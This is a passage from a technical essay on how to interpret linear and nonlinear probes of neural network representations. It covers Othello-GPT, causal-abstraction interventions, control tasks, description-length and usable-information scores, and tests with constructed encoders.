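The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) on 20 million games of random legal moves in the board game Othello. The network received only the moves, not the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. For categories like these, a linear classifier replaces linear regression, and its error rate replaces R².

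The linear probes' error never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Small nonlinear networks used as probes reached an error of 1.7% on the trained network and about 25% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of by colour. Linear probes on the same network then reached an error of 0.4%, lower than that of the nonlinear probes for colour.

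| Probe | Labels | Lowest error in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

Simple algebra shows how relabelling can make such a difference. For each square, let c be 1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty. Let s be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The relative label is u = sc, with 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", so c = su. If the network stores u and s linearly, a linear probe can read off u but can't multiply it by s to get c. Because turns alternate, u has almost no correlation with c over a whole game. A nonlinear probe can learn the multiplication. A linear probe for colour can still separate empty squares from occupied ones, which probably accounts for much of its success.

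We can compute each set of labels from the other if we know whose turn it is. The two experiments therefore support the same claim if we allow any invertible map, but if we allow only affine maps, one fails and the other succeeds. Even the success is a weaker result than an R² of 1, because a classifier only needs the codes to fall on the correct side of a boundary.

This freedom to choose the target could make recovery up to an affine map a trivial claim. We could define "twisted position" and "twisted velocity" as new ground-truth variables, and the twisted encoder would then have a perfect linear R². The choice of target therefore needs some support besides the probe's score. In Othello, the rules provide some of that support. As *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, whether a move is legal depends on which discs are the player's and which are the opponent's,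 so the network doesn't need to represent absolute colour.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the relative labels. They added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the network's internal activations, then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. When they changed a disc's owner, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it. A more complicated intervention based on a nonlinear probe averaged 0.12 errors. Some of the network's attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier moves, attended only to one player's moves and switched players every turn.

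## Nonlinear probes, and why an unrestricted class says nothing

A linear probe recovers almost nothing from the oscillator's twisted encoder, although the codes determine position and velocity exactly. A nonlinear probe can do better because it can predict each variable as a curved function of all the codes. We score it as before, by its R² on held-out data. But more flexible probes get high scores more easily, and with no restriction on the probe, every encoder that preserves the information about the variables gets a perfect score.

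### The usual probes

Most researchers use a small neural network, kernel ridge regression or boosted trees. A neural network with one hidden layer (a simple multilayer perceptron) computes

prediction = Σ_k a_k max(0, w_k·ẑ + b_k) + c.

With two codes, each term is flat on one side of a line and slopes on the other, so the sum is a surface folded along many lines. With enough folds, the sum can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like.

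Kernel ridge regression instead compares new codes ẑ with the codes ẑ_k of each training example:

prediction = Σ_k α_k exp(−‖ẑ − ẑ_k‖² / 2ℓ²).

The length ℓ sets how close an example must be to have much influence. The weights α_k minimise the squared error plus a penalty on rough functions. With enough examples and a weak enough penalty, this method can also approximate any continuous function.

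To boost trees, we fit a small decision tree to the variable, fit a second tree to the errors of the first, and so on, then add up all the predictions. If each tree makes only one split, the total is a function of the first code plus a function of the second, so the probe can't represent any interaction between them. On the twisted encoder, the R² of such a probe is at most 0.45, because the two codes are independent and the best scores from each code alone, 0.20 and 0.25, add up. Trees with several splits don't have this limit.

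Given enough units, examples or splits, all three methods can therefore approximate any reasonable function of the codes. If there are as many codes as variables, this corresponds to recovery up to any invertible map.

### Why a perfect score comes for free

Suppose the probe may be any function at all. A perfect score then follows in three steps:

1. The observation determines the variables, so some function r gives z = r(x). For the oscillator, r is the inverse of g.
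2. The encoder is injective, meaning that it never gives two observations the same codes. Some function e therefore recovers the observation from the codes, x = e(ẑ).
3. It follows that z = r(e(ẑ)). The probe can be this combined function, and its R² is 1.

These steps don't depend on training. The raw observation passes the same test, with r as the probe. The test also succeeds for every other quantity that the observation determines, such as the energy or the tenth decimal digit of the position. If success with an unrestricted probe is evidence that a network "learned velocity", it is equally good evidence that the network learned that digit.

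For the twisted encoder, we can write the decoding function down. With s = ẑ₁² + ẑ₂²,

q = ẑ₁ cos s + ẑ₂ sin s,
v = ẑ₂ cos s − ẑ₁ sin s.

Here are the scores of all five encoders.

| Encoder | R², linear probe | R², unrestricted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled | 1 | 1 |
| Cubed | 0.60 | 1 |
| Rotated | 1 | 1 |
| Twisted | 0.04 | 1 |
| Noise | 0 | 0 |

The unrestricted probe separates the noise encoder from the others but doesn't distinguish among the rest. A perfect score shows only that the encoder hasn't destroyed the information about the ground-truth variables.

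Many untrained networks also satisfy the second step. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with random weights is injective at every layer with probability 1. For any two texts, the weights that would give both the same activations have probability zero. There are only countably many pairs of texts, so the probability that any pair shares the same activations is also zero. The proof treats activations as exact real numbers and considers all the positions in a text together.

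### Probing as a measurement of information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made the argument about language models. They defined probing as estimating the mutual information between a property, such as a word's part of speech, and a network's representation of the word. They used BERT, which gives each word a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence.

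The argument uses the data-processing inequality, which states that applying a function to data can't add information. If f is injective, then

I(z; x) ≥ I(z; f(x)) ≥ I(z; f⁻¹(f(x))) = I(z; x),

so all these quantities are equal. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, provided that no two sentences share the same vectors. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about BERT.

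They still recommended using the best-performing probe available, however complex. If H_q is the probe's average prediction error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer, then

I(z; ẑ) ≥ H(z) − H_q(z | ẑ).

A better probe gives a tighter lower bound on the information, so using one is sound advice for measuring information. But the exact amount would be the same for BERT and for the plain sentence, which is a reason to measure something else. They proposed that future work should define how easily a probe can extract a property.

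Their experiments show how far real probes are from the ideal. They compared BERT with fastText in eleven languages. FastText gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In principle we can work out the word from its BERT vector, so BERT can't contain less information than fastText. They trained 50 neural networks for each estimate and kept the best. Even so, BERT's estimated information about part of speech was higher than fastText's in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower.

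*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the error in such comparisons is the difference between the two probes' errors. Sampling error aside, the Turkish probe on BERT must therefore have underestimated the true value by at least 0.13 bits more than the probe on fastText did.

### The same problem with interventions

One response is that decoding a variable is not enough, and that we should change it inside the network and see whether the output changes as expected. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) developed this idea into a general method. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables, looks for parts of the network that match them, and tests the match by intervening on those parts. On a difficult language-inference task, a BERT-based model partly followed the algorithm behind the data, while less accurate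 models did not.

Sutter and colleagues test the method on a simpler task. A network receives two pairs of objects and should answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair, then compares the two results. To test whether the network has a variable for "the first pair matches", we run it on a base input where only the first pair matches, so the answer is no. We then take a source input whose first pair doesn't match, and copy the relevant part of its activations into the base run. A network that follows the algorithm will now answer yes, because neither pair counts as matching. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

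To define "the relevant part", researchers use an alignment map φ, an invertible function of a layer's activations. They apply φ, swap some of the resulting coordinates, apply φ⁻¹, and let the network continue. This swaps individual neurons if φ is the identity, and directions in activation space if φ is orthogonal. The class they choose φ from therefore plays the same role as the allowed class G in recovery.

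Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ may be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer gives different activations for different inputs.
- From every layer, suitable activations can produce any of the possible outputs.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable, in the right order, and a spare neuron in every layer.
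- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs φ one layer at a time. Only countably many activation patterns can occur, and a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so φ can give every pattern its own value in every coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the whole pattern, and therefore the value of whichever variable we assigned to that coordinate.

A swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that never occurs naturally, so we are still free to choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. The swapped coordinate identifies the source run and the others identify the base run, so together they determine the algorithm's answer. We let φ⁻¹ send the combination to activations from which the rest of the network produces that answer. Because the network is continuous, there are uncountably many such activations, so we can use different ones for each combination.

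The algorithm's answers are now built into φ, and the network only has to turn suitable activations into outputs. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The proof shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it from data.

### Training the maps

Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned by training reversible neural networks to serve as φ. They began with a small network that had learned the two-pairs task almost perfectly. With orthogonal maps, accuracy dropped substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the separate results for each pair are no longer available there. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. On networks with random weights, the most complex map reached more than 80% accuracy in the best of five runs.

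The next experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Each text mentions two people, one of whom gives or says something to the other, and the model should name that other person. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the giver or speaker was mentioned first or second. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size.

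The theorem assumes a network that can do the task. An untrained model can't, so these results go beyond the theorem. Without a swap, φ and φ⁻¹ cancel out, and the model gives its usual wrong answers. But interchange accuracy counts only runs with a swap, and in those runs φ⁻¹ can output activations that happen to produce the right name.

The two smallest models never learned the task, and they matched the algorithm less well after full training than with random weights. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the models' activations had become concentrated in a few directions, which made the information harder to reach. An eight-layer map matched the largest model to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Linear maps came close to this only at the end of training, and their scores roughly followed the model's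 accuracy. This seems to favour linear maps, although Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that preference formally, and linear maps sometimes did better than the model.

The nonlinear maps also failed in some cases. One algorithm for the two-pairs task copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. No map scored much above 50% for this algorithm, which is about chance, although the activations seem to identify the first object. Sutter and colleagues attribute this failure to the limited capacity of their reversible networks. In the language task, a map trained on one set of names did poorly on texts with different names.

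Interventions therefore don't remove the problem by themselves. A successful swap shows that the inserted activations have the predicted effect, but not that the network would ever produce those activations or that its later layers normally use the variable. An unrestricted map can produce the effect even if they don't, while a rotation has little capacity to do so. The interventions on Othello-GPT were convincing because they only added a fixed direction to the activations.

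### Implementing an algorithm and explaining a network

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the theorem to an older dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a physical system implements a computation whenever we can map its states onto the computation's states, then almost anything implements almost any computation. Later philosophers hoped to avoid this by also requiring the right causal relations between the system's parts. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if we may redefine the parts at will.

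The same problem arises in a small circuit that takes four bits as input. Component D₁ checks whether the first two bits are equal. Component D₂ computes the answer to the two-pairs task directly from all four bits, and the output copies D₂. No component checks whether the last two bits are equal, but D₁ and D₂ have the same value exactly when they are. Replacing D₂ with "D₁ equals D₂" therefore loses no information and recovers the missing variable. But to change the result for the first pair in these new terms, we also have to change D₂, because the output doesn't depend on D₁.

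Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, the circuit and the network implement all these algorithms, but they argue that not all such claims are explanatory. A good explanation should predict what the system does with new inputs, and a map that fails on unfamiliar names doesn't do this. Sutter and colleagues also emphasise generalisation, so the two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. They differ mainly over whether generalisation belongs in the definition of implementation or in the standard for a good explanation.

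### Noise, finite data and lost information

The three-step argument needs exact codes. Suppose that we add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each code of the oscillator. For the rotated encoder, the best possible R² is 1/(1 + σ²). For the twisted encoder, a Gaussian integral gives

R² = (1 + σ²)³ / (1 + 10σ² + 5σ⁴)².

| Noise σ | Rotated | Twisted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
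| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.34 |

A small error in the codes changes the apparent energy, so the decoder rotates the state back by the wrong angle. With noise, even an unrestricted probe can therefore distinguish between some invertible encoders.

If the observation x is noisy, it may not fully determine z. No probe on the codes can then score higher than the best possible prediction from x, so we should compare the probe's score with that ceiling instead of with 1. In the extreme case, a single sharp photograph of the oscillator shows its position but gives no information about its velocity, so the ceiling for velocity is 0.

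A probe's score also depends on how much training data it has. If we replace the twisted encoder's angle with θ = 100(q² + v²), the encoder is still invertible, but near an amplitude of 3 the codes make a full turn each time the amplitude changes by about 0.01. A general-purpose probe would need an enormous number of examples to learn to undo this rotation, so it would fail in practice, even though the unrestricted score is still 1.

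A good score from a real nonlinear probe therefore shows at least that the probe could learn the decoding function from the amount of data it was given. In the Othello experiments, small nonlinear probes did far better on the trained network than on the untrained one. The moves determine the board, so if the untrained network is injective, both networks contain all the information about the board. The better scores show that training made this information easier to extract, and limiting a probe's complexity or training data can help measure that difference.

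Finally, some encoders do discard information. For example, a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero can give different inputs the same activations. If an encoder reduces images with varying lighting to a few numbers, finding that velocity survived is informative. But a small set of numbers doesn't guarantee that anything was lost, since a single exact number can store several variables in its digits. The finding is more informative if noise or limited precision restricts what each number can hold.

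### What a failure to decode can show

If no function of the codes predicts velocity, then no linear or monotone function does either. A negative result for the unrestricted class therefore rules out every kind of recovery, as the noise encoder's score of 0 does. A positive result shows only that some function of the codes predicts velocity, and that function may not be linear or monotone.

In practice, we only see particular probes fail. A failure is good evidence that the codes lack the information in a reasonably simple form if the probe would probably have found it in that form. One check is to train the same kind of probe on the observation. If it can predict velocity from the observation but not from the codes, the encoder has either discarded velocity or made it harder to extract. Another check uses the data-processing inequality. If a probe succeeds on a later layer but fails on an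 earlier one that supplies all of the later layer's input, the earlier layer must also contain the information, and the probe on that layer missed it.

Nonlinear encodings can still be real. A network's layers are nonlinear, so they can use variables that a linear probe would miss. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which language models arranged the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks encoded each symbol's identity as a vector's direction and its place in the sequence as the vector's order of magnitude. However, Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model nonlinearly encoded a variable with a demonstrated causal role.

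When a linear probe fails and a flexible one succeeds, the network may encode the variable nonlinearly, or the probe may have done most of the computation needed to recover it. The score alone can't distinguish these cases. A specific hypothesis about the form of the encoding is easier to test. For example, the hypothesis that direction encodes the symbol and magnitude encodes its place allows far fewer functions than a general-purpose probe does, so it is much less likely to fit by accident.

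## Restrictions that give a nonlinear probe's score meaning

Researchers who suspect that a network stores a variable in a curved form need a flexible probe to find it, but a perfect score from an unrestricted probe shows only that the codes still determine the variable. To learn more, they can compare the score with baselines, penalize the probe's complexity, require it to fail on other variables, or test it on unfamiliar states. With each of these remedies, they again have to choose a class of functions or a penalty for complicated ones, a choice that an unrestricted probe seemed to avoid.

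### Raw input and untrained networks

The simplest check is to train the same kind of probe on the raw observation. Eastwood and colleagues did this on MPI3D, a dataset of robot-arm photographs. A small neural network predicted the seven variables from the pixels with an informativeness of 0.99. It did equally well from VAE codes and slightly worse, at 0.96, from β-VAE codes, so by this score neither model improved on the pixels.

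An untrained network of the same architecture shows how much of a score comes from the architecture alone. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested ELMo, a language model whose recurrent layers read a sentence in both directions. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from the first of these layers and 96.6% from the second. When an untrained recurrent layer replaced them, accuracy was still 96.3%. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, ran a similar comparison with a nonlinear probe. Training the layer raised accuracy by only two percentage points on parts of speech (from 95.7% to 97.8%), but by almost nine on types of phrase (from 77.6% to 86.4%). Both baselines kept ELMo's trained word vectors, so the comparisons measure only what training added to the layers that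 combine words.

Pimentel and colleagues use another baseline of this kind when they compare BERT with fastText. The difference between the two estimates is the information that context adds once we know the word. Even for grammatical relations between words, which depend heavily on context, BERT's estimated advantage over fastText was at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

If a trained network beats these baselines, training has made the variable easier for this probe to extract, but we still don't know what form the variable takes. The comparison is less informative when scores are near the maximum. It also isn't quite fair when the raw input has thousands of numbers and the network has ten codes, because the probe on the raw input then has many more weights to fit.

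### Control tasks with random labels

Hewitt and Liang designed a control task to test whether a probe reads a property from the codes or learns the task itself. Each distinct word gets one random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real parts of speech, and keeps it in every sentence. No grammatical rule predicts these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

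| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real task but 21.6 points better on random tags, so most of its extra capacity was useful only for memorising. Dropout, the most popular way to restrict such probes, did not reduce this memorising, but cutting the hidden layer to ten units did, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

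Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, because knowing a language includes remembering which words are nouns.

More fundamentally, control accuracy measures what the probe could learn, not what the codes contain. A probe that can memorise random tags may still have solved the real task by a simple rule. The selectivity of 4.5 is therefore no evidence that ELMo lacks parts of speech, and the linear probe's 97.2% accuracy suggests that ELMo represents them quite simply.

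Accuracy on the control task also depends on the representation, which can contain information that helps to predict even random labels. The same linear probe learned random tags with 75.7% accuracy on the untrained layer, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second (calculated by subtracting selectivity from accuracy on the real task). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are harder to identify in the second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the same difficulty. Its method, which prompts the language model instead of attaching a classifier, reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, even though other tests had indicated that it was selective.

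*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. By that standard, the untrained layer also encodes the property, because the linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6 there.

Control tasks work best when they target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one language model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.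 Position alone therefore can't explain the probes' scores, but other shortcuts still might.

For the oscillator, we could cut the plane of states into small cells and give each cell a random value for the probe to predict. A linear probe would fail this task on both the rotated and the twisted codes. A probe that succeeds on the rotated codes can learn almost any function of two numbers, probably including the one that undoes the twist.

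### Paying for the probe in bits

Voita and Titov score a probe by the length of a message instead of by accuracy. Alice knows the codes and the labels, Bob knows only the codes, and Alice has to send him the labels. With K equally likely labels and no probe, n labels take n log₂ K bits. A good probe p shortens this to −Σ log₂ p(label | codes), but Bob needs the probe too, so the bits needed to convey it count towards the total.

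They price the probe in two ways. In the variational code, Alice and Bob agree in advance on a probability distribution α over the probe's weights. Alice then sends a narrower distribution β, which costs KL(β‖α) bits, where KL measures how far β departs from α. Weights that need high precision or unusual values cost more. In the online code, Alice never sends the weights. Both of them train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. If t₁ is the size of the first block and θ_i are the weights after block i, the length is

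L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_θi(labels in block i+1 | codes).

A probe that learns from few examples gives a short message.

On ELMo's word vectors, before any recurrent layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on parts of speech (93.7%). But random tags needed longer messages, at 267 kilobits compared with 163 for parts of speech under the variational code, and 302 compared with 173 under the online code. Across ten probe designs on the word vectors, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly eight times and message length never did. Training with the variational code also removes unneeded neurons. On the first recurrent layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for parts of speech, but only to 272 and 260 for random tags.

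A function's code length still depends on the α and training algorithm that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, and different choices would give short codes to other functions. Voita and Titov's two codes gave similar results, but they note that earlier researchers working with images found the variational code far less efficient than the online one. Message lengths are also comparable only for the same number of labels. The number of bits needed to describe the probe grows much more slowly than the number of labels, so with enough data the rotated and twisted encoders would need nearly the same number of bits per label.

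### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, set a limit instead of a price. They fix a family V of allowed predictors and define

H_V(z | ẑ) = the lowest average of −log f(z | ẑ) over predictors f in V,
I_V(ẑ → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | ẑ),

where H_V(z) is the same minimum for predictors that ignore the codes. If V contains every predictor, the usable information I_V is the ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with normal errors of variance ½, it is R² times the variance of z. The linear probe and the unrestricted one therefore measure the same quantity for different families.

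If predictions must be linear, undoing the twist in the codes raises the usable information about position from 0.04 to 1. Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can't create mutual information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message. An encrypted text contains everything the plain text does, but a reader who can't break the cipher learns nothing from it. In this sense, BERT's vectors can contain more usable information than the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues knew of no other attempt to define how easily a probe can extract a property, except possibly Xu and colleagues' work.

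*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) stresses that usable information also depends on the direction of prediction. The encoder that returned position, velocity and energy was an example of this for linear probes.

Restricting the family can also make the score easier to estimate from limited data. Xu and colleagues prove that for linear predictors with bounded weights, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. However, their theory allows any family whose predictors can ignore the codes, so it gives no reason to prefer one such family over another.

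### Loss-capacity curves

Eastwood and colleagues train probes of different capacities and plot test error against capacity. With no limit on capacity, probes on the raw observation, the rotated codes and the twisted codes all reach an R² of 1. The curves show how much capacity a probe needs to reach that score on each input.

Take polynomials of increasing degree as probes for the oscillator. The twisted codes are independent standard normals, so we can work out the best polynomial of each degree exactly. The function that recovers position splits into uncorrelated terms of degree 1, 3, 5 and so on. (Each is a weighted sum of the two codes multiplied by a Laguerre polynomial in ẑ₁² + ẑ₂².) The k-th term accounts for a share k · 0.8^(k−1)/25 of the variance, and using the first k terms leaves an error of

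1 − R² = 0.8^k (1 + 0.2k).

| Degree of the probe | Coefficients | R², rotated | R², twisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 21 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 55 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 19 | 210 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 29 | 465 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 1,830 | 1 | 0.99 |

The rotated encoder needs three coefficients per variable, while the twisted one needs nearly two thousand. The position of the curve for the raw observation depends on g.

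Eastwood and colleagues summarise such a curve by its explicitness,

E = 1 − A / [½ (κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_b − ℓ*)],

where A is the area between the curve and its own lowest point, κ is the capacity, ℓ_b is the error of always guessing the mean, and ℓ* is the lowest possible error. The rotated encoder has an E of 1. For the twisted encoder, odd degrees from 1 to 59 give an E of 0.50. If we measure capacity by the logarithm of the degree, E falls to −0.16, and if we return to the plain degree and extend the series to 199, it rises to 0.85. The full curve is safer to interpret than this summary.

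E can also be perfect when there is nothing to extract. The noise encoder's error is the same at every capacity, so A is 0 and E is 1, and the failure shows up only in the informativeness.

The capacity of a neural network is harder to define than the degree of a polynomial. Eastwood and colleagues counted the parameters beyond those of a linear probe, which favors large representations because even a linear probe on them has many weights. On MPI3D, E was 0.82 for the raw pixels, 0.71 for the VAE's codes, 0.74 for autoencoders with 5 codes, and 0.93 for those with 500. They also reported size, S = d/m, to make this advantage visible. It is the number of variables divided by the number of codes, and was about 0.01 for the 500-code autoencoders. Switching from a logarithmic to a linear scale of capacity left the ranking of representations mostly unchanged, except for raw pixels with neural-network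 probes.

Across the 30 autoencoders, E correlated with performance on later tasks at 0.96 when the probes and the later models were both neural networks, and at 0.88 when both were forests. But the later models all had low capacity, and each task's target was either a weighted sum of the variables or a threshold on one of them. Such a test should favor a score that rewards predicting the variables well with low-capacity probes.

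### Requiring the probe to fail

An encoder that stores everything passes any test that only requires a flexible probe to predict certain variables, but it fails if the probe must also be unable to predict others. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) studied networks trained on pairs of related views, such as two crops of one photograph. They call the variables that both views share "content" and those that may differ "style". Under their assumptions, an encoder that gives both views the same codes, and otherwise spreads the codes as evenly as possible, recovers the content up to an invertible map, meaning that its codes contain all the information about content and no other information about the observation.

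Because this is recovery only up to blocks, a flexible probe's success at predicting content means little by itself. Its failure to predict style supports the claim, because a flexible probe on the raw input could predict both. For the two oscillators in one picture, suppose an encoder nonlinearly mixes the left one's two state variables into two codes. A flexible probe recovers the left state perfectly from these codes but cannot recover the right state at all. If the encoder had mixed all four variables, this pattern would disappear.

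Von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated five content and five style variables and trained five codes. They used kernel ridge regression as the probe.

| Simulated variables | R², content | R², style |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, all style variables change | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Independent, each style variable changes with probability 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| As above, with correlations within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.37 |
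| As above, with style also depending on content | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The encoder may not have failed despite the 0.80, because codes that hold only content also predict style when style depends on content. We should therefore compare the score with what the same probe achieves from the true content variables, not with 0. A conditional independence test goes further by checking whether the codes still depend on style once we know the content. Joshi and colleagues include one such score, T-MEX, in their comparison of metrics.

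However, dependence between the blocks can't explain the 0.37, because content contains no information about style in that setting, so some style must have leaked into the codes. A small leak presumably matters more when the style variables are correlated, since one leaked quantity then helps to predict several of them.

The same test works on rendered images with seven classes of object. After the network was trained on pairs of small crops, its codes predicted the background's hue with an R² of 1.00, but predicted positions, rotations and the other hues with an R² of about 0, and the object's class only at chance. When the training also distorted the colours, the codes predicted the class perfectly and the spotlight's position with an R² of 0.93, but the background's hue with an R² of only 0.02.

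A weak probe makes an exclusion test easier to pass. With a linear probe, the twisted encoder would appear to exclude position, even though its codes determine position. If a powerful probe fails, that is stronger evidence of exclusion, but even a powerful probe could miss a variable hidden in the later digits of a code. The noise encoder passes every exclusion test, so a probe must also recover content from the codes.

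### Unfamiliar states and small samples

We can also test a probe by fitting it on some states and scoring it on others. Suppose we fit a linear probe to the twisted encoder using only gentle swings, with q² + v² below 0.2. The twist is small there, and the R² on other gentle swings is 0.998. Over the full range of swings, the same probe has an R² of about −1.2, much worse than guessing the mean. For the rotated encoder, the score stays at 1.

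A flexible probe may fail this test because of how the probe itself extrapolates. Kernel ridge regression's predictions fade to a constant far from the training examples, so it would fail on large swings even with the rescaled encoder. The test therefore favours functions that the chosen probe extrapolates correctly, which is again a preference for some class of functions.

Limiting the number of training examples has a similar effect. An ordinary least-squares fit of the degree-59 polynomial needs at least 1,830 examples, while the linear probe for the rotated encoder needs three. Hewitt and Liang found that smaller training sets made part-of-speech probes more selective with little loss of accuracy, but they substantially reduced accuracy on grammatical relations. A probe trained on a small sample can therefore miss a variable that is present but takes many examples to learn. In Eastwood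 and colleagues' experiments, differences between representations shrank as the data set grew, so a ranking based on small samples may not hold for large ones.

### What could justify the choice

Sutter and colleagues argue that if we stop assuming linear encoding, we have no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. We still have reasons to choose one class of maps or complexity penalty over another, although each reason has limits.

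An identifiability theorem can supply the class of transformations, so the researcher doesn't choose the probe to suit the result. For example, if the theorem predicts recovery up to a rotation, a linear probe tests that prediction. But theorems describe optimal solutions under assumptions that real data often violate. Training can also recover the variables up to a narrower class than the theorem guarantees. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' most complicated simulation, a linear probe predicted content with an R² of 0.98, although the theorem guarantees recovery only up to an invertible map. And when a theorem allows any invertible map, it doesn't determine how complex the probe should be.

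We could instead limit the probe to functions that later layers can compute. Pimentel and colleagues see this as the real motive behind many simple probes. The limit ties the score to the network, since a variable that no later layer can extract can't affect the output. Each neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, which is an argument for linear probes. But several layers together can compute highly nonlinear functions, so the limit depends on how many layers we count. The network also may not use a variable that its later layers could extract, and only an intervention can show whether it does.

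The intended use of the codes can also determine the choice of probe. If a linear controller will steer the oscillator from a network's codes, the relevant score is the linear R² for position and velocity, even if a larger probe could do better. The drawback is that the score then depends on what will use the codes as well as on the network. For example, when Eastwood and colleagues gave their probes linear mixtures of the true MPI3D variables, explicitness was 1.0 for neural-network probes and 0.72 for random forests.

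## Stress tests on encoders whose correct score is known

A low score on a trained network can mean that training failed or that the score doesn't suit the problem, and we can't tell which from the number alone. Constructed encoders, like those of Carbonneau and colleagues, avoid this problem because we know their correct score in advance. The oscillator's five encoders serve the same purpose, but position and velocity are independent, and there are exactly two codes for them. Joshi and colleagues, in a study published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, tested constructed encoders on dependent variables, with missing and surplus codes, and with small samples.

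They also surveyed the scores used in 62 conference and journal papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning. MCC was used in 25 papers, R² in nine, DCI in two and MIG in none. Several papers reported no standard score. Causal representation learning tries to recover variables that influence one another, so the variables are normally dependent. MCC appeared in 29% of the papers from that field and in 61% of those on nonlinear ICA.

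### Four variables, two degrees of freedom

Joshi and colleagues use a circuit as their running example. Current flows through a resistor, and sensors record the temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. Two laws connect these quantities:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)),
V = IR,

where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀ and α is a property of the material. Once we set the temperature and the current, the resistance and the voltage follow. The circuit therefore has four variables but only two degrees of freedom.

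It also illustrates four ways in which variables can be related. Temperature and current are independent if separate sources set them. A thermostat would make them correlated, although neither would determine the other. Resistance is a function of temperature alone. Voltage is a function of current and resistance together, and neither alone determines it.

An encoder that returns only T and I has lost nothing, because we can compute the other two variables from its codes. An encoder that returns only T and R also has two codes, but it has lost the current. A good score should distinguish these two encoders. Joshi and colleagues turn this into one of four requirements:

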